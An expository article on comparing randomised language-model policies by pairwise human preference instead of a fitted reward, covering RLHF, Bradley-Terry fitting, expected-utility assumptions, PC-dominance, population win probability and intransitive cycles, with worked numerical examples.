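# Ranking randomised AI policies by pairwise human preference instead of a reward score

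## Randomised policies, human comparisons and reward scores

Pairwise comparison is a rule for choosing between two options whose outcomes depend on chance. It selects the option that is more likely to turn out better than the other. The rule comes from random social choice, the part of voting theory in which an election may end in a lottery over the candidates instead of a single winner. It is relevant to AI because a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, also answers partly by chance and may reply differently to the same question. Comparing two models therefore means comparing two lotteries, usually on the evidence of people's choices between pairs of answers. Instead of using pairwise comparison, which needs no score, developers mostly turn those choices into a numerical score for each answer and then prefer the model with the higher average score.

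### A language model as a lottery

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given the text so far. The software draws one token, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). The model is therefore a policy, a rule that assigns each prompt x a probability distribution π(y | x) over responses y.

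The word "policy" comes from reinforcement learning, the study of programs that learn from rewards. A policy maps each state of an environment to a distribution over actions, and each action changes the state. Lambert points out that the set-up is much simpler for language models. The prompt is the state, the entire response is a single action, and in the standard set-up the response has no influence on the next prompt. At any one prompt, the policy is therefore a lottery, meaning a probability distribution over a fixed set of alternatives.

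Take the prompt "I'm struggling with a loss", which Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, use to show how people can want different things from a chatbot. Suppose that four responses are possible:

- a offers secular comfort and says that healing takes time;
- b mixes secular and religious comfort;
- c appeals to the person's faith;
- d is a stock reply.

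Zhang and colleagues built a similar survey, with two responses from opposite ends of a scale of values, a balanced response, and a model's default answer. One policy might give a, b, c and d the probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Another might always answer b, which makes it a pure policy. Real models have vastly more possible responses, but four are enough for nearly everything that follows.

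### What annotators supply

An annotator is a person who reads a prompt and two responses and says which response is better. Some interfaces also ask how strong the preference is. Lambert describes an eight-point scale from early work at Anthropic, running from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference for the other, but the developers still reduced each judgement to a win or loss before training on it. Other interfaces show several responses at once. If an annotator picks b out of four, we learn that b beats a, c and d, but not how those three compare with each other. Comparisons are practical because people find it much easier to say which of two answers they prefer than to score each one consistently from day to day.

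The notation y ≻ y′ means "y is better than y′". *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) defines P(y ≻ y′) as the probability that a random annotator from the population prefers y to y′ at the given prompt. In other words, it is the share of annotators who prefer y. If 73 annotators in 100 prefer a to b and the other 27 prefer b to a, then P(a ≻ b) = 0.73 and P(b ≻ a) = 0.27. A tie counts as half for each response, so the two shares always add up to one. Four responses form six pairs and therefore give six shares. These don't record which annotator held which preference, so quite different mixtures of individual rankings can produce the same six numbers.

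Few datasets come close to measuring such a share. Zhang and colleagues count 169,352 comparisons in Anthropic's early public dataset and 27,172 in the later PRISM dataset, both with one annotator per prompt. Their own dataset, Community Alignment, has 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in five countries, and at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts. Even with ten judgements, a share near one half has a standard error of about 16 percentage points. For prompts without that many judgements, P(y ≻ y′) is an extrapolation from other prompts and other people.

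The data also cover only the responses that annotators saw. Zhang and colleagues sampled sets of four responses from each of 21 models, and on average only 15 percent of the sets contained any response that leaned towards traditional values. So under ordinary sampling, annotators might seldom see a response like c, no matter how many people would have chosen it.

### From comparisons to a reward

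Models are usually trained on such data with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF starts from a reference model, a language model that has already learned to answer questions by imitating examples. Two steps follow. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) credits this design to 2017 work by Christiano and colleagues.

The first step fits a reward, a function r(x, y) that gives every response a single number. The link between rewards and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that each response has a hidden strength s, always positive, and that y beats y′ with probability s(y) / (s(y) + s(y′)). Writing each strength as e^r turns this into

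P(y ≻ y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Equal rewards give a share of 50 percent, and reward gaps of 1, 2 and 3 give 73, 88 and 95 percent. The share depends only on the gap, so adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change it.

In practice the reward function is itself a language model, altered to put out one number instead of a next token. For each recorded comparison, in which an annotator preferred y⁺ to y⁻, it incurs the loss

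−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)).

The loss is 0.05 when the reward model scores the winner 3 points above the loser, 0.69 when it scores the two equally, and 3.05 when it scores the loser 3 points above the winner. Training lowers the total loss over the dataset, which amounts to finding the rewards that make the observed choices most probable.

Suitable rewards may not exist. Four responses have four rewards, one of which can be set to zero without changing any predicted share, so the other three must reproduce six shares. This works only if the odds of preferring a to c equal the odds of preferring a to b multiplied by the odds of preferring b to c. When 73 percent prefer a to b and 73 percent prefer b to c, the Bradley-Terry model requires 88 percent to prefer a to c. If the true figure is 60 percent, no rewards fit. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee,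 Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) starts from the comparisons and shows that suitable rewards exist exactly when the odds of y beating y′ equal h(y) / h(y′) for some positive function h. It also proves that when this condition fails, the fit gives the Bradley-Terry shares closest to the true ones, with each pair weighted by how often it occurs in the data. Collecting different pairs from the same people can therefore produce different rewards. The fit always returns a ranking, even when majorities prefer a to b, b to c and c to a, and under ideal conditions that ranking matches the Borda count, an old voting method.

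### Raising the expected reward

The second step changes the policy so that its responses earn more reward on average, with a penalty for moving away from the reference model π_ref. At each prompt, training looks for the policy π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where E is the average over responses drawn from π. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over the same draws. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π puts probability where π_ref puts little. Developers include it because the reward is only a stand-in for what people want, fitted to a limited sample, and a policy that chases it without restraint tends to find its mistakes.

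If training could choose any distribution, the exact solution would be π(y | x) proportional to π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β). Suppose the reference model gives each of the four responses a probability of 25 percent and the fitted rewards are 2, 1, 0 and −1. The solution then depends on β as follows.

| Response | Reward | Reference | β = 2 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 25% | 45.5% | 64.4% | 86.5% |
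| b | 1 | 25% | 27.6% | 23.7% | 11.7% |
| c | 0 | 25% | 16.7% | 8.7% | 1.6% |
| d | −1 | 25% | 10.2% | 3.2% | 0.2% |

As β shrinks towards zero, all the probability moves to a. An average cannot exceed its largest term, so without the penalty some pure policy is always among the best. Any remaining randomness comes from the reference model and the penalty. The objective does not reserve a share of the answers for b to reflect the 27 percent of annotators who preferred it to a.

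A popular shortcut, direct preference optimisation, merges the two steps. It solves the formula above for r in terms of π and substitutes the result into the Bradley-Terry loss, so that the policy learns from the comparisons without a separate reward model. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the derivation. The method makes the same assumptions about people's choices. According to Lambert, training on human preferences is now one part of a longer process that also includes imitation of examples and reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer.

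### What the average takes for granted

Maximising average reward ranks lotteries by expected utility: multiply the utility of each outcome by its probability, add up, and prefer the larger total. The classic defence is a theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern from the 1940s, which *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) describes as the formal basis for the principle. It concerns someone who can compare lotteries, and it has four conditions, all of which *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) counts among the requirements of rational preference:

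- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: whoever ranks p at least as high as q, and q at least as high as s, ranks p at least as high as s.
- Independence: mixing p and q with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, leaves their order unchanged.
- Continuity: if q lies between p and s, some mixture of p and s is exactly as good as q.

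A person's preferences meet all four exactly when some utility function on outcomes ranks every lottery by its expected value.

The theorem starts from preferences between lotteries, but annotators supply preferences between single responses, which are much less informative. An order of outcomes is ordinal information, and any numbers that rise in the same order represent it equally well. Expected utility needs cardinal information, in which the sizes of the gaps between the numbers also matter.

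This example is adapted from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015). An annotator ranks the four responses a, b, c and d from best to worst. Policy p answers b or c with equal probability, and policy q answers a or d with equal probability. If the responses have utilities of 5, 4, 2 and 0, p has an expected utility of 3 and q has 2.5, so p is better. If the utility of a is 10 instead of 5, the annotator's ranking stays the same, but q's expected utility rises to 5, so q is better. An annotator who always answers by this ranking could therefore compare single responses any number of times without revealing which policy they prefer.

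Questions about lotteries could measure how strongly an annotator prefers one outcome to another. An annotator who prefers a to b and b to d could be asked what chance of a, with d as the alternative, would be exactly as good as getting b for certain. If the answer is three quarters, then b's utility is three quarters of the way from d's to a's. Ramsey, and later von Neumann and Morgenstern, proposed measuring utility this way. Even then, the zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary, so one annotator's utilities cannot simply be added to another's. The standard pipeline does not include such questions. *The Sign Estimator* (2025), a paper on aligning models to people who disagree, acknowledges in a footnote that its utilities are defined over fixed outcomes, not over lotteries as the classic theorem behind summing them would require.

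The Bradley-Terry model instead gets its gaps from how often people choose one response over another. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, object that frequency is a poor measure of importance. Nearly everyone prefers a response without an obvious spelling error to the same response with it, and nearly everyone prefers sound medical advice to dangerous advice. Because the shares are about equal, the model assigns about equal gaps. A related problem arises when people disagree. If 60 percent choose a over c, the fitted gap is 0.41 whether the majority prefers a slightly and the minority prefers c intensely, or the reverse.

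Whitfill and Slocum also prove that no method that uses only ordinal comparisons can always identify the model its developer would most prefer. In their example, one model fixes a critical medical error on one prompt, worth 100 units, and another makes improvements worth 0.2 units on each of two other prompts. The second model wins on two of the three prompts. This result is as much a problem for counting wins as it is for reward fitting.

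Their remedy is to ask annotators how much they would pay for the better response. They collected more than 25,000 such judgements from five annotators. On held-out pairs, a model trained on these amounts had a squared error 56 percent smaller than a Bradley-Terry model trained on wins and losses. Part of that lead is unsurprising, since the first model was trained on the quantity it had to predict. The payments were also hypothetical. The result is decent evidence that choice frequencies do not track what people say they would pay, but weaker evidence that stated payments are the right scale.

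Most developers have only human comparisons. Research on learning from preferences generally assumes that a reward underlies them, but *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (2023) describes decision problems that have a best policy even though no expected reward expresses the preferences. A reward score may therefore be unnecessary. An annotator can say which of two policies' responses to the same prompt is better without scoring either, so the policies themselves might also be compared in pairs.

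## Three ways one randomised policy can beat another

Policy p can beat policy q in three senses. For a single annotator, p beats q if that person is more likely to find p's answer better than worse. For a group of annotators, p beats q if at least one leans towards p and none leans towards q. For a population, p beats q if a random person is more likely to choose p's answer than q's. One of these can be true while another is false, and the comparisons that developers usually collect show only whether the third is true.

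### One annotator's preference

The earlier prompt about a loss has responses a (secular comfort), b (mixed comfort), c (an appeal to faith) and d (a stock reply). Policy m gives them probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and its rival always answers b. Ruth, an annotator, ranks the responses a, b, c, d from best to worst. She prefers m's answer when m draws a (probability 0.4) and the rival's when m draws c or d (combined probability 0.3). When m draws b, the two answers are the same. Since 0.4 is more than 0.3, Ruth has a PC preference for m.

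In general, annotator i has a PC preference for lottery p over lottery q when

Σ p(x) q(y) > Σ q(x) p(y),

where both sums run over the pairs in which annotator i ranks x above y. The left side is the probability that p's draw is better, and the right side is the probability that q's draw is better. Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the draws are independent, as they are when two models answer separately. If the sides are equal, the annotator is indifferent. The annotator's margin, φᵢ(p, q), is the left side minus the right side. Ruth's margin for m is 0.1.

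The formula uses only a ranking. By expected utility, the choice between an even chance of b or c and an even chance of a or d depended on how good a was. Under PC preference, the utility of a is irrelevant. Ruth is indifferent because a beats both b and c, while d loses to both. Brandt, Lederer and Suksompong (2022), in *Incentives in Social Decision Schemes with Pairwise Comparison Preferences*, work through the same pair and add a third lottery, b for certain. Ruth is also indifferent between b for certain and an even chance of a or d, but she prefers b for certain to an even chance of b or c, so indifference isn't transitive. Strict PC preferences can even form a cycle.

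Ruth only ranks responses. Whoever compares the policies then combines her ranking with each policy's probabilities to work out her PC preference. That preference is therefore an inference about which policy she would want, and it is correct only if she cares how often she gets the better answer, not how much better it is.

### A utility function for pairs of lotteries

The rule has several names. Blyth wrote about it in 1972, and Blavatskyy's *Axiomatization of a Preference for Most Probable Winner* quotes it as "the criterion of the maximum likelihood to be the greatest". According to Brandl and Brandt's *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (2017), Packard called it the rule of expected dominance in *Cyclical preference logic* (1982). Fishburn's *Nontransitive measurable utility* (1982) supplied the general theory behind it.

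An ordinary utility function gives each lottery a number. Fishburn's skew-symmetric bilinear (SSB) utility function gives a number φ(p, q) to each pair of lotteries, and a positive number means that p is preferable to q. Two equations define it:

φ(p, q) = −φ(q, p)

φ(λp + (1 − λ)r, q) = λφ(p, q) + (1 − λ)φ(r, q), for any λ between 0 and 1.

Swapping the lotteries flips the sign, and mixing two lotteries mixes their values in the same proportion. It follows that the values for pairs of single responses determine all the others:

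φ(p, q) = Σ p(x) q(y) φ(x, y), summed over all x and y.

*Universal Pareto dominance and welfare for plausible utility functions* (Aziz, Brandl and Brandt, 2015) defines PC preference by setting φ(x, y) to 1 if the annotator ranks x above y, −1 if the annotator ranks y above x, and 0 otherwise. Substituting these values into the sum recovers the margin φᵢ(p, q). Expected utility is also an SSB function, with φ(x, y) = u(x) − u(y). The entries for Ruth's ranking and the utilities 5, 4, 2 and 0 from the earlier example are as follows.

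| Pair | PC entry | Expected-utility entry |
|---|---|---|
| a over b | 1 | 1 |
| a over c | 1 | 3 |
| a over d | 1 | 5 |
| b over c | 1 | 2 |
| b over d | 1 | 4 |
| c over d | 1 | 2 |

Comparing an even chance of b or c with an even chance of a or d gives four equally likely pairs: b–a, b–d, c–a and c–d. The PC entries for these pairs are −1, 1, −1 and 1, which average zero. The expected-utility entries are −1, 4, −3 and 2, which average 0.5. This equals the difference between the two policies' expected utilities, 3 and 2.5.

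Expected-utility entries always add up along a chain. The step from a to b is worth 1 and the step from b to c is worth 2, so the step from a to c is worth 3. PC entries need not add up. All three steps are worth 1 under PC, so no utility function could reproduce Ruth's PC preferences. Brandl and Brandt identify the exception, an annotator who only sorts responses into two grades, such as acceptable and unacceptable. For that annotator, the PC margin is p's chance of an acceptable response minus q's, and the two theories agree.

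Blavatskyy compares the rule with regret theory, in which people anticipate how they would feel about having picked the other option. Regret theorists usually assume that one large disappointment weighs more than the two smaller ones that make it up. With PC entries it weighs less, because the large disappointment counts as 1 and the two smaller ones count as 1 + 1.

Blavatskyy's 2006 article also lists four conditions on a person's choices that together amount to PC preference: solvability, convexity, symmetry and "fanning-in". The first three are close to Fishburn's conditions for an SSB function. Fanning-in concerns lotteries that nearly always give the best or the worst outcome, and it requires that differences among the rare outcomes stop mattering as those outcomes become rarer.

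Suppose one policy answers a 99 percent of the time and d 1 percent of the time, and a second answers a 98.9 percent of the time and b 1.1 percent of the time. The first policy gives the better answer when it draws a and the second draws b, which happens with probability 1.089 percent. It gives the worse answer whenever it draws d, which happens with probability 1 percent. Ruth therefore has a PC preference for the first policy. By the utilities in the table, she should choose the second, which has an expected utility of 4.989, compared with 4.95 for the first. Her PC preference would stay the same even if d were dangerous medical advice. This is a serious objection to using the rule for a chatbot whose rare failures can do great harm.

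### When every utility function agrees

Stochastic dominance is a more cautious way to compare lotteries using only a ranking. Lottery p stochastically dominates q for a given annotator if, for every response x, p is at least as likely as q to give a response that the annotator ranks at least as high as x. This holds exactly when p has at least as much expected utility as q under every utility function that fits the ranking.

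By Ruth's ranking, m stochastically dominates a policy that gives each response a probability of 25 percent. The chance of a is 40 percent under m and 25 percent under the other policy, the chance of a or b is 70 percent compared with 50, and the chance of a, b or c is 90 percent compared with 75. But m does not stochastically dominate the policy that always answers b. It is more likely to answer a but less likely to answer a or b, so either policy can have the higher expected utility under utilities that fit Ruth's ranking.

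Stochastic dominance is transitive, because each of its defining inequalities is, but it leaves many pairs unranked. PC preference ranks every pair, if only as a tie, but is not transitive in general. If p stochastically dominates q, the annotator's PC margin for p is at least zero, so the two criteria never contradict each other. Aziz and colleagues derive this from a result of Fishburn's, but it also has a short direct proof. For a fixed q, each response x gets a score equal to the probability that a draw from q is worse than x minus the probability that it is better. A better response never has a lower score, so stochastic dominance guarantees that p's average score is at least as high as q's. Since p's average score is φᵢ(p, q) and q's average score against itself is zero, φᵢ(p, q) ≥ 0.

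Against the 25 percent policy, a, b, c and d score 0.75, 0.25, −0.25 and −0.75. Weighting these scores by m's probabilities gives Ruth a PC margin of 0.25 for m.

Aziz and colleagues also define bilinear dominance, which requires every SSB function that fits the ranking to agree, not just every expected utility function. They show that stochastic dominance preserves every ranking made by bilinear dominance, and PC preference preserves every ranking made by stochastic dominance. In their example, an annotator ranks a above b and b above c. A lottery with a two-thirds chance of a and a one-third chance of c is PC-preferred to getting b for certain, by a margin of one third. Stochastic dominance doesn't rank that pair, since b might be almost as good as a. PC preference can rank more pairs because it assumes that every win counts the same.

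### Improvements to which nobody objects

So far there has been one annotator. We now add Hugh, who ranks the responses c, b, a, d, and Joan, who ranks them a, c, b, d. The table gives their margins for two policies against the policy that always answers b.

| Annotator | Ranking | Policy m | Even chance of a or c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | a, b, c, d | +0.1 | 0 |
| Hugh | c, b, a, d | −0.3 | 0 |
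| Joan | a, c, b, d | +0.5 | +1 |
| Average | | +0.1 | +0.33 |

Lottery p PC-dominates lottery q when

φᵢ(p, q) ≥ 0 for every annotator i, and φᵢ(p, q) > 0 for at least one.

This is a Pareto improvement, a change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off, judged by PC preferences. An even chance of a or c PC-dominates choosing b for certain, because Joan prefers it and Ruth and Hugh are indifferent. Policy m does not PC-dominate b, because Hugh prefers b.

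PC-dominance compares policies before they draw their answers. Half the time, the even mixture gives Hugh a response he ranks below b. He accepts the mixture in the sense that it is just as likely to give him one he ranks above b. Aziz and colleagues also studied lotteries that nothing PC-dominates, which are surprisingly awkward to work with.

### Winning across the population

The third relation brings everyone together in one probability. Draw a response from p, draw another from q, pick an annotator at random and ask which response is better. With ties counted as half, p's population win probability is

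W(p, q) = Σ p(x) q(y) P(x ≻ y), summed over all x and y, with P(x ≻ x) = ½.

The population margin is M(p, q) = 2W(p, q) − 1, the probability that p beats q minus the probability that it loses. Policy p wins in the population when W(p, q) exceeds one half, that is, when M(p, q) is positive.

Two of the three annotators prefer a to b, two prefer c to b, and nobody prefers d to b. Policy m therefore beats the policy that always answers b with probability

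0.4 × ⅔ + 0.3 × ½ + 0.2 × ⅔ + 0.1 × 0 = 0.55.

Its margin is 0.1, which is also the average in the table. This is no coincidence. Annotator i's entry for x and y is 1, 0 or −1, and averaging these entries over all annotators gives P(x ≻ y) − P(y ≻ x). Since φᵢ(p, q) is a weighted sum of such entries, with the same weights for everybody, the population margin must be the average of the individual margins:

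M(p, q) = (1/n) Σ φᵢ(p, q), summed over the n annotators.

PC-dominance implies a population win. If p PC-dominates q, no term in the sum is negative and at least one is positive, so M(p, q) > 0 and W(p, q) > ½. (If the population is described by proportions instead of a head count, the people with a strict preference must make up a positive share.) The converse fails, because policy m wins 55 percent of comparisons against b even though Hugh objects.

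Brandl and Brandt call the population relation pairwise utilitarianism because it adds up everybody's SSB utilities. They illustrate it with 100 delegates who must choose among four budgets, A to D. Budget C PC-dominates an even chance of A or D, because 45 delegates prefer C to both and each of the other 55 ranks C between them. The population margin is 0.45. Budget B also beats C in the population, by 55 delegates to 45, but it does not PC-dominate C because those 45 delegates prefer C.

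A population win also differs from a majority vote between the two policies. If Joan is replaced by a second annotator who ranks the responses as Ruth does, two of the three annotators have a PC preference for m, each with a margin of 0.1. Hugh's margin is still −0.3, so the average is slightly below zero and m wins only about 48 percent of comparisons. A majority vote would still favour m, because it counts Ruth's weak preference as much as Hugh's stronger one. The two methods agree when both policies are pure, since every individual margin is then 1, 0 or −1.

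The natural extension to a set of prompts is to compute the margin between the two policies on each prompt and average over prompts. Fishburn and LaValle (1987) studied preferences of this form in *A Nonlinear, Nontransitive and Additive-Probability Model for Decisions Under Uncertainty*, with possible states of the world in place of prompts.

### What anonymous comparisons determine

Suppose a dataset contains many comparisons at one prompt but does not record who made each one. If there are enough comparisons from a representative sample of people, they determine the share P(x ≻ y) for every pair the dataset covers. W(p, q) depends only on these shares and the policies' own probabilities, so the population relation needs no Bradley-Terry model and no reward. It is well defined even for the earlier shares that no rewards fit. When 60 percent of people prefer a to c and 73 percent prefer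 b to c, a policy that picks a or b with equal probability beats c with probability (0.60 + 0.73)/2, or 66.5 percent.

The main requirement is that the preference data cover every pair used in the calculation. If nobody had compared a with c, a developer would have to assume the share for that pair. Using the Bradley-Terry model's figure of 88 percent would put the mixture's win probability at about 80 percent, which is 14 percentage points too high.

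Coverage is also a matter of degree. Suppose that the responses in a dataset came from an older model μ, with two independent draws for each comparison. One can estimate W(p, q) by weighting each comparison between x and y by p(x)q(y) / (μ(x)μ(y)). If p draws c 20 percent of the time and μ drew it 1 percent of the time, the weight for any comparison with c on p's side includes a factor of 20, so a few judgements can change the estimate substantially. If μ never drew c, no weighting can make up for the missing comparisons. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026) face the same problem in *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, where they estimate a policy's average reward from logged responses. Standard estimators need similar probability ratios, but companies that sell access to a model often don't disclose the probabilities. The estimates are also noisy where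 the new policy favours responses that are rare in the log.

Anyone who can run both policies doesn't need the weights. They can draw fresh answers from each policy, show each pair to a random annotator and count the wins. With 1,000 independent comparisons, the standard error of the win rate is at most 1.6 percentage points.

Anonymous comparisons cannot do the same for PC-dominance, however many are collected. As an example, the table shows two possible sets of rankings of three responses, x, y and z, by four annotators. It also shows each annotator's margin for x against an even chance of y or z.

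| Annotator | Profile A | Margin in A | Profile B | Margin in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x, y, z | +1 | x, y, z | +1 |
| 2 | x, z, y | +1 | x, z, y | +1 |
| 3 | x, y, z | +1 | y, x, z | 0 |
| 4 | z, y, x | −1 | z, x, y | 0 |

In both profiles, three of the four annotators prefer x to y, three prefer x to z, and the four split evenly over y and z. Because these anonymous shares are the same, x beats the mixture with probability ¾ in both. But x PC-dominates the mixture only in profile B, where one annotator prefers y to x and a different one prefers z to x. In profile A, both preferences belong to the same annotator, who therefore ranks x last and objects.

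The shares are sometimes enough to tell whether p PC-dominates q. If p's population margin is zero or negative, p cannot PC-dominate q, because dominance would make the margin positive. If both policies are pure, PC-dominance means that no annotator prefers q's response and at least one prefers p's, which the shares for that single pair can show. With mixtures, the shares may not be enough, because each annotator's margin depends on several comparisons at once.

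The remedy is to ask the same annotator for several comparisons at the same prompt and record the answers together. Here two comparisons, x against y and x against z, are enough to distinguish profile A, where someone rejects x both times, from profile B, where no one does. In general, each annotator would have to compare every possible response from p with every possible response from q, or rank all of these responses.

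A choice among three responses already links comparisons. Combined with the pairwise shares, such choices reveal how many annotators rank x last:

share who rank x last = 1 − P(x ≻ y) − P(x ≻ z) + share who pick x out of three.

In profile A this is 1 − ¾ − ¾ + ¾, or one quarter, and in profile B it is 1 − ¾ − ¾ + ½, or zero. With four responses there are 24 possible rankings, and shares of this kind no longer determine how common each ranking is.

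Even linked comparisons cannot prove that a population has no objectors. If none of 300 randomly chosen annotators objects, up to 1 percent of the population might still object, at 95 percent confidence. People also sometimes misclick or change their minds, so a few apparent objectors in a large sample might not be real unless they object again when asked a second time.

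## Cycles from a single consistent annotator

Three policies can form a circle in which each is more likely than not to beat the next, even when there is only one annotator and she never contradicts herself. Ruth's ranking is enough to show this. She still ranks the four responses to the prompt about a loss a, b, c, d, from secular comfort down to the stock reply. Brandl and Brandt supply the policies:

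- p always answers c;
- q answers a with probability 2/5 and d with probability 3/5;
- r answers b with probability 3/5 and d with probability 2/5.

Policy p gives the better answer when q draws d and the worse one when q draws a, so its margin over q is 3/5 − 2/5 = 1/5. Policy q beats r whenever q draws a, which has probability 2/5. It loses when q draws d and r draws b, which has probability 3/5 × 3/5 = 9/25, and the two tie when both draw d. The margin of q over r is therefore 10/25 − 9/25 = 1/25. Policy r beats p when r draws b and loses when r draws d, so its margin over p is 1/5.

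Ruth therefore prefers p to q, q to r, and r to p, so no ranking of the three policies fits all three preferences. With ties counted as half a win, the win probabilities are 60, 52 and 60 percent.

Mathematicians call this the Steinhaus-Trybuła paradox, after a short note that Steinhaus and Trybuła published in 1959. Dice later made the paradox famous, although the note doesn't mention them, according to *Intransitive Dice* (2013). An appendix to *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), a paper on language models, gives an example with three policies that draw whole numbers, where a larger number is always better. The first draws 2, 4 or 9 with equal probability, the second 1, 6 or 8, and the third 3, 5 or 7. The first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each with probability 5/9. All three sets average 5, so if the numbers were rewards, the policies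 would tie on expected reward.

### Where the circle comes from

*Approximately Dominating Sets in Elections* (Charikar, Ramakrishnan and Wang, 2025) relates the paradox to voting by treating each die as a candidate and each possible joint roll as a voter. For the policies above, a joint roll is one response from each policy, and Ruth's ranking of those responses is that voter's ranking of the policies.

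| Draws from p, q, r | Probability | Order of the policies |
|---|---|---|
| c, a, b | 24% | q, r, p |
| c, a, d | 16% | q, p, r |
| c, d, b | 36% | r, p, q |
| c, d, d | 24% | p, then q and r tied |

Each row is a valid ranking, and the cycle appears only when we add up the rows. p is above q in 60 percent of draws, r is above p in 60 percent, and q is above r in 40 percent but below it in 36 percent. Majority votes among people can also form a cycle, called a Condorcet cycle, but here the rankings differ because of chance, and Ruth's opinion is the same in every row.

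*The Intransitive Dice Kernel* (Sah and Sawhney, 2023) cites a theorem of Moon and Moser that any list of which die should beat which, however many dice it covers, can be matched by some set of dice. So, given enough responses to draw from, policies can show any pattern of pairwise wins even when the annotator ranks the responses in one fixed order.

### Why the cycle needs four responses

With only three responses, a, b and c, Ruth's PC preferences cannot cycle. Her margin for p over q is then positive exactly when

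(1 − p(c)) / (1 − p(a)) > (1 − q(c)) / (1 − q(a)).

The numerator is the chance of avoiding the worst response, and the denominator is the chance of missing the best. Each policy has a single score, so the policies can always be ranked. A policy that always answers a has an infinite score and beats every other policy. A policy that answers a or c with equal probability scores 0.5/0.5 = 1, and so does one that always answers b, so Ruth is indifferent between them. The formula follows from a utility function and a set of weights that Brandl and Brandt give in a footnote. It also works for any number of responses if the annotator sorts them into only three grades.

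A fourth grade makes a cycle possible. If a policy x gives every response some probability, the policies that tie with it lie on a line through x when there are three responses and on a plane when there are four. On that plane, the margin between two policies is proportional to the area of the triangle they form with x, and its sign depends on whether the turn around x from the first policy to the second is clockwise or anticlockwise. Three policies that form a triangle around x therefore each beat the next in a cycle.

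The argument fails only if the constant of proportionality is zero. Write m(x, y) for the margin between two single responses. The constant is nonzero whenever the following number is:

m(a, b)·m(c, d) − m(a, c)·m(b, d) + m(a, d)·m(b, c).

With Ruth's PC entries, which are all 1, the number is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, so cycles exist. With the expected-utility entries from the earlier table, it is 1 × 2 − 3 × 4 + 5 × 2 = 0. It is zero for every expected-utility function because expected utility never produces cycles.

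### When a reward exists and the cycle survives

Cycles can occur even when every response has a true reward and the Bradley-Terry model describes people's choices exactly, so the paradox does not depend on a ranking leaving out how much better one response is than another.

Suppose that a, b, c and d have rewards of 9, 6, 3 and 0. An annotator now chooses with some randomness and picks c over d, for example, 95.3 percent of the time. The probability that p beats q is

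0.4 × σ(3 − 9) + 0.6 × σ(3 − 0) = 0.573.

The same calculation gives 50.9 percent for q against r and 59.1 percent for r against p, so the cycle remains. The expected rewards are 3 for p and 3.6 for both q and r. Ranking by expected reward would put p last, although p wins most of its comparisons with q.

The cycle forms because the logistic curve flattens as the reward gap grows. Doubling the gap from 3 to 6 raises the win probability only from 95.3 to 99.8 percent. When q draws a, its answer is 6 points better than p's, and when it draws d, 3 points worse. The 6-point advantage counts for hardly more than the 3-point disadvantage, which occurs more often. If win probability rose linearly with the reward gap, it would depend only on the difference in expected reward, and no cycle could form.

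Shrinking the rewards to 6, 4, 2 and 0 moves the comparisons to a steeper part of the curve. Policy q then beats r only 49.7 percent of the time, which removes the cycle, since r now beats both p and q, and p beats q. But the cycle can still occur with these rewards if the mixtures are slightly different, as the table shows. In every row, p always answers c, and q and r answer d whenever they do not give the response listed.

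| Rewards of a, b, c, d | q's chance of a | r's chance of b | p beats q | q beats r | r beats p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 6, 3, 0 | 40% | 60% | 57.3% | 50.9% | 59.1% |
| 6, 4, 2, 0 | 40% | 60% | 53.6% | 49.7% | 57.6% |
| 6, 4, 2, 0 | 42% | 55% | 51.8% | 52.8% | 53.8% |
| 3, 2, 1, 0 | 37% | 51% | 50.5% | 50.3% | 50.5% |

These figures come from the formula for population win probability, not from an experiment. The cycle is tiny in the last row, where neighbouring responses have reward gaps of 1, which correspond to ordinary 73 percent preferences. But under the Bradley-Terry model, the test number from the previous section equals the product of all six margins, which cannot be zero if the four rewards are different. There must therefore be three policies over those responses that form a cycle.

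An evaluator would need about 11,000 comparisons to distinguish 50.9 percent from an even split by two standard errors, so one who collected 1,000 would probably report q and r as tied.

### How strong a cycle can be

In Brandl and Brandt's example, q beats r by the smallest margin in the cycle, partly because both policies often draw d and tie. Suppose we add a fifth response, e, which Ruth ranks below d, and r draws e wherever it used to draw d. Those ties become wins for q, and the three win probabilities are now 60, 64 and 60 percent.

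A small adjustment makes all three win probabilities equal. If q draws a with probability 0.382 and d otherwise, while r draws b with probability 0.618 and e otherwise, every link in the cycle has a win probability of (√5 − 1)/2, or about 61.8 percent. This is the highest possible value for the weakest link in a cycle of three independent lotteries.

Longer cycles can be stronger. Vuksanovic and Hildebrand (2020), in *On cyclic and nontransitive probabilities*, give the maximum for a cycle of n independent lotteries as

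1 − 1 / (4 cos²(π/(n + 2))).

| Lotteries in the cycle | Highest possible weakest link |
|---|---|
| 3 | 61.8% |
| 4 | 66.7% |
| 5 | 69.2% |
| 6 | 70.7% |
| 10 | 73.2% |
| Limit for long cycles | 75% |

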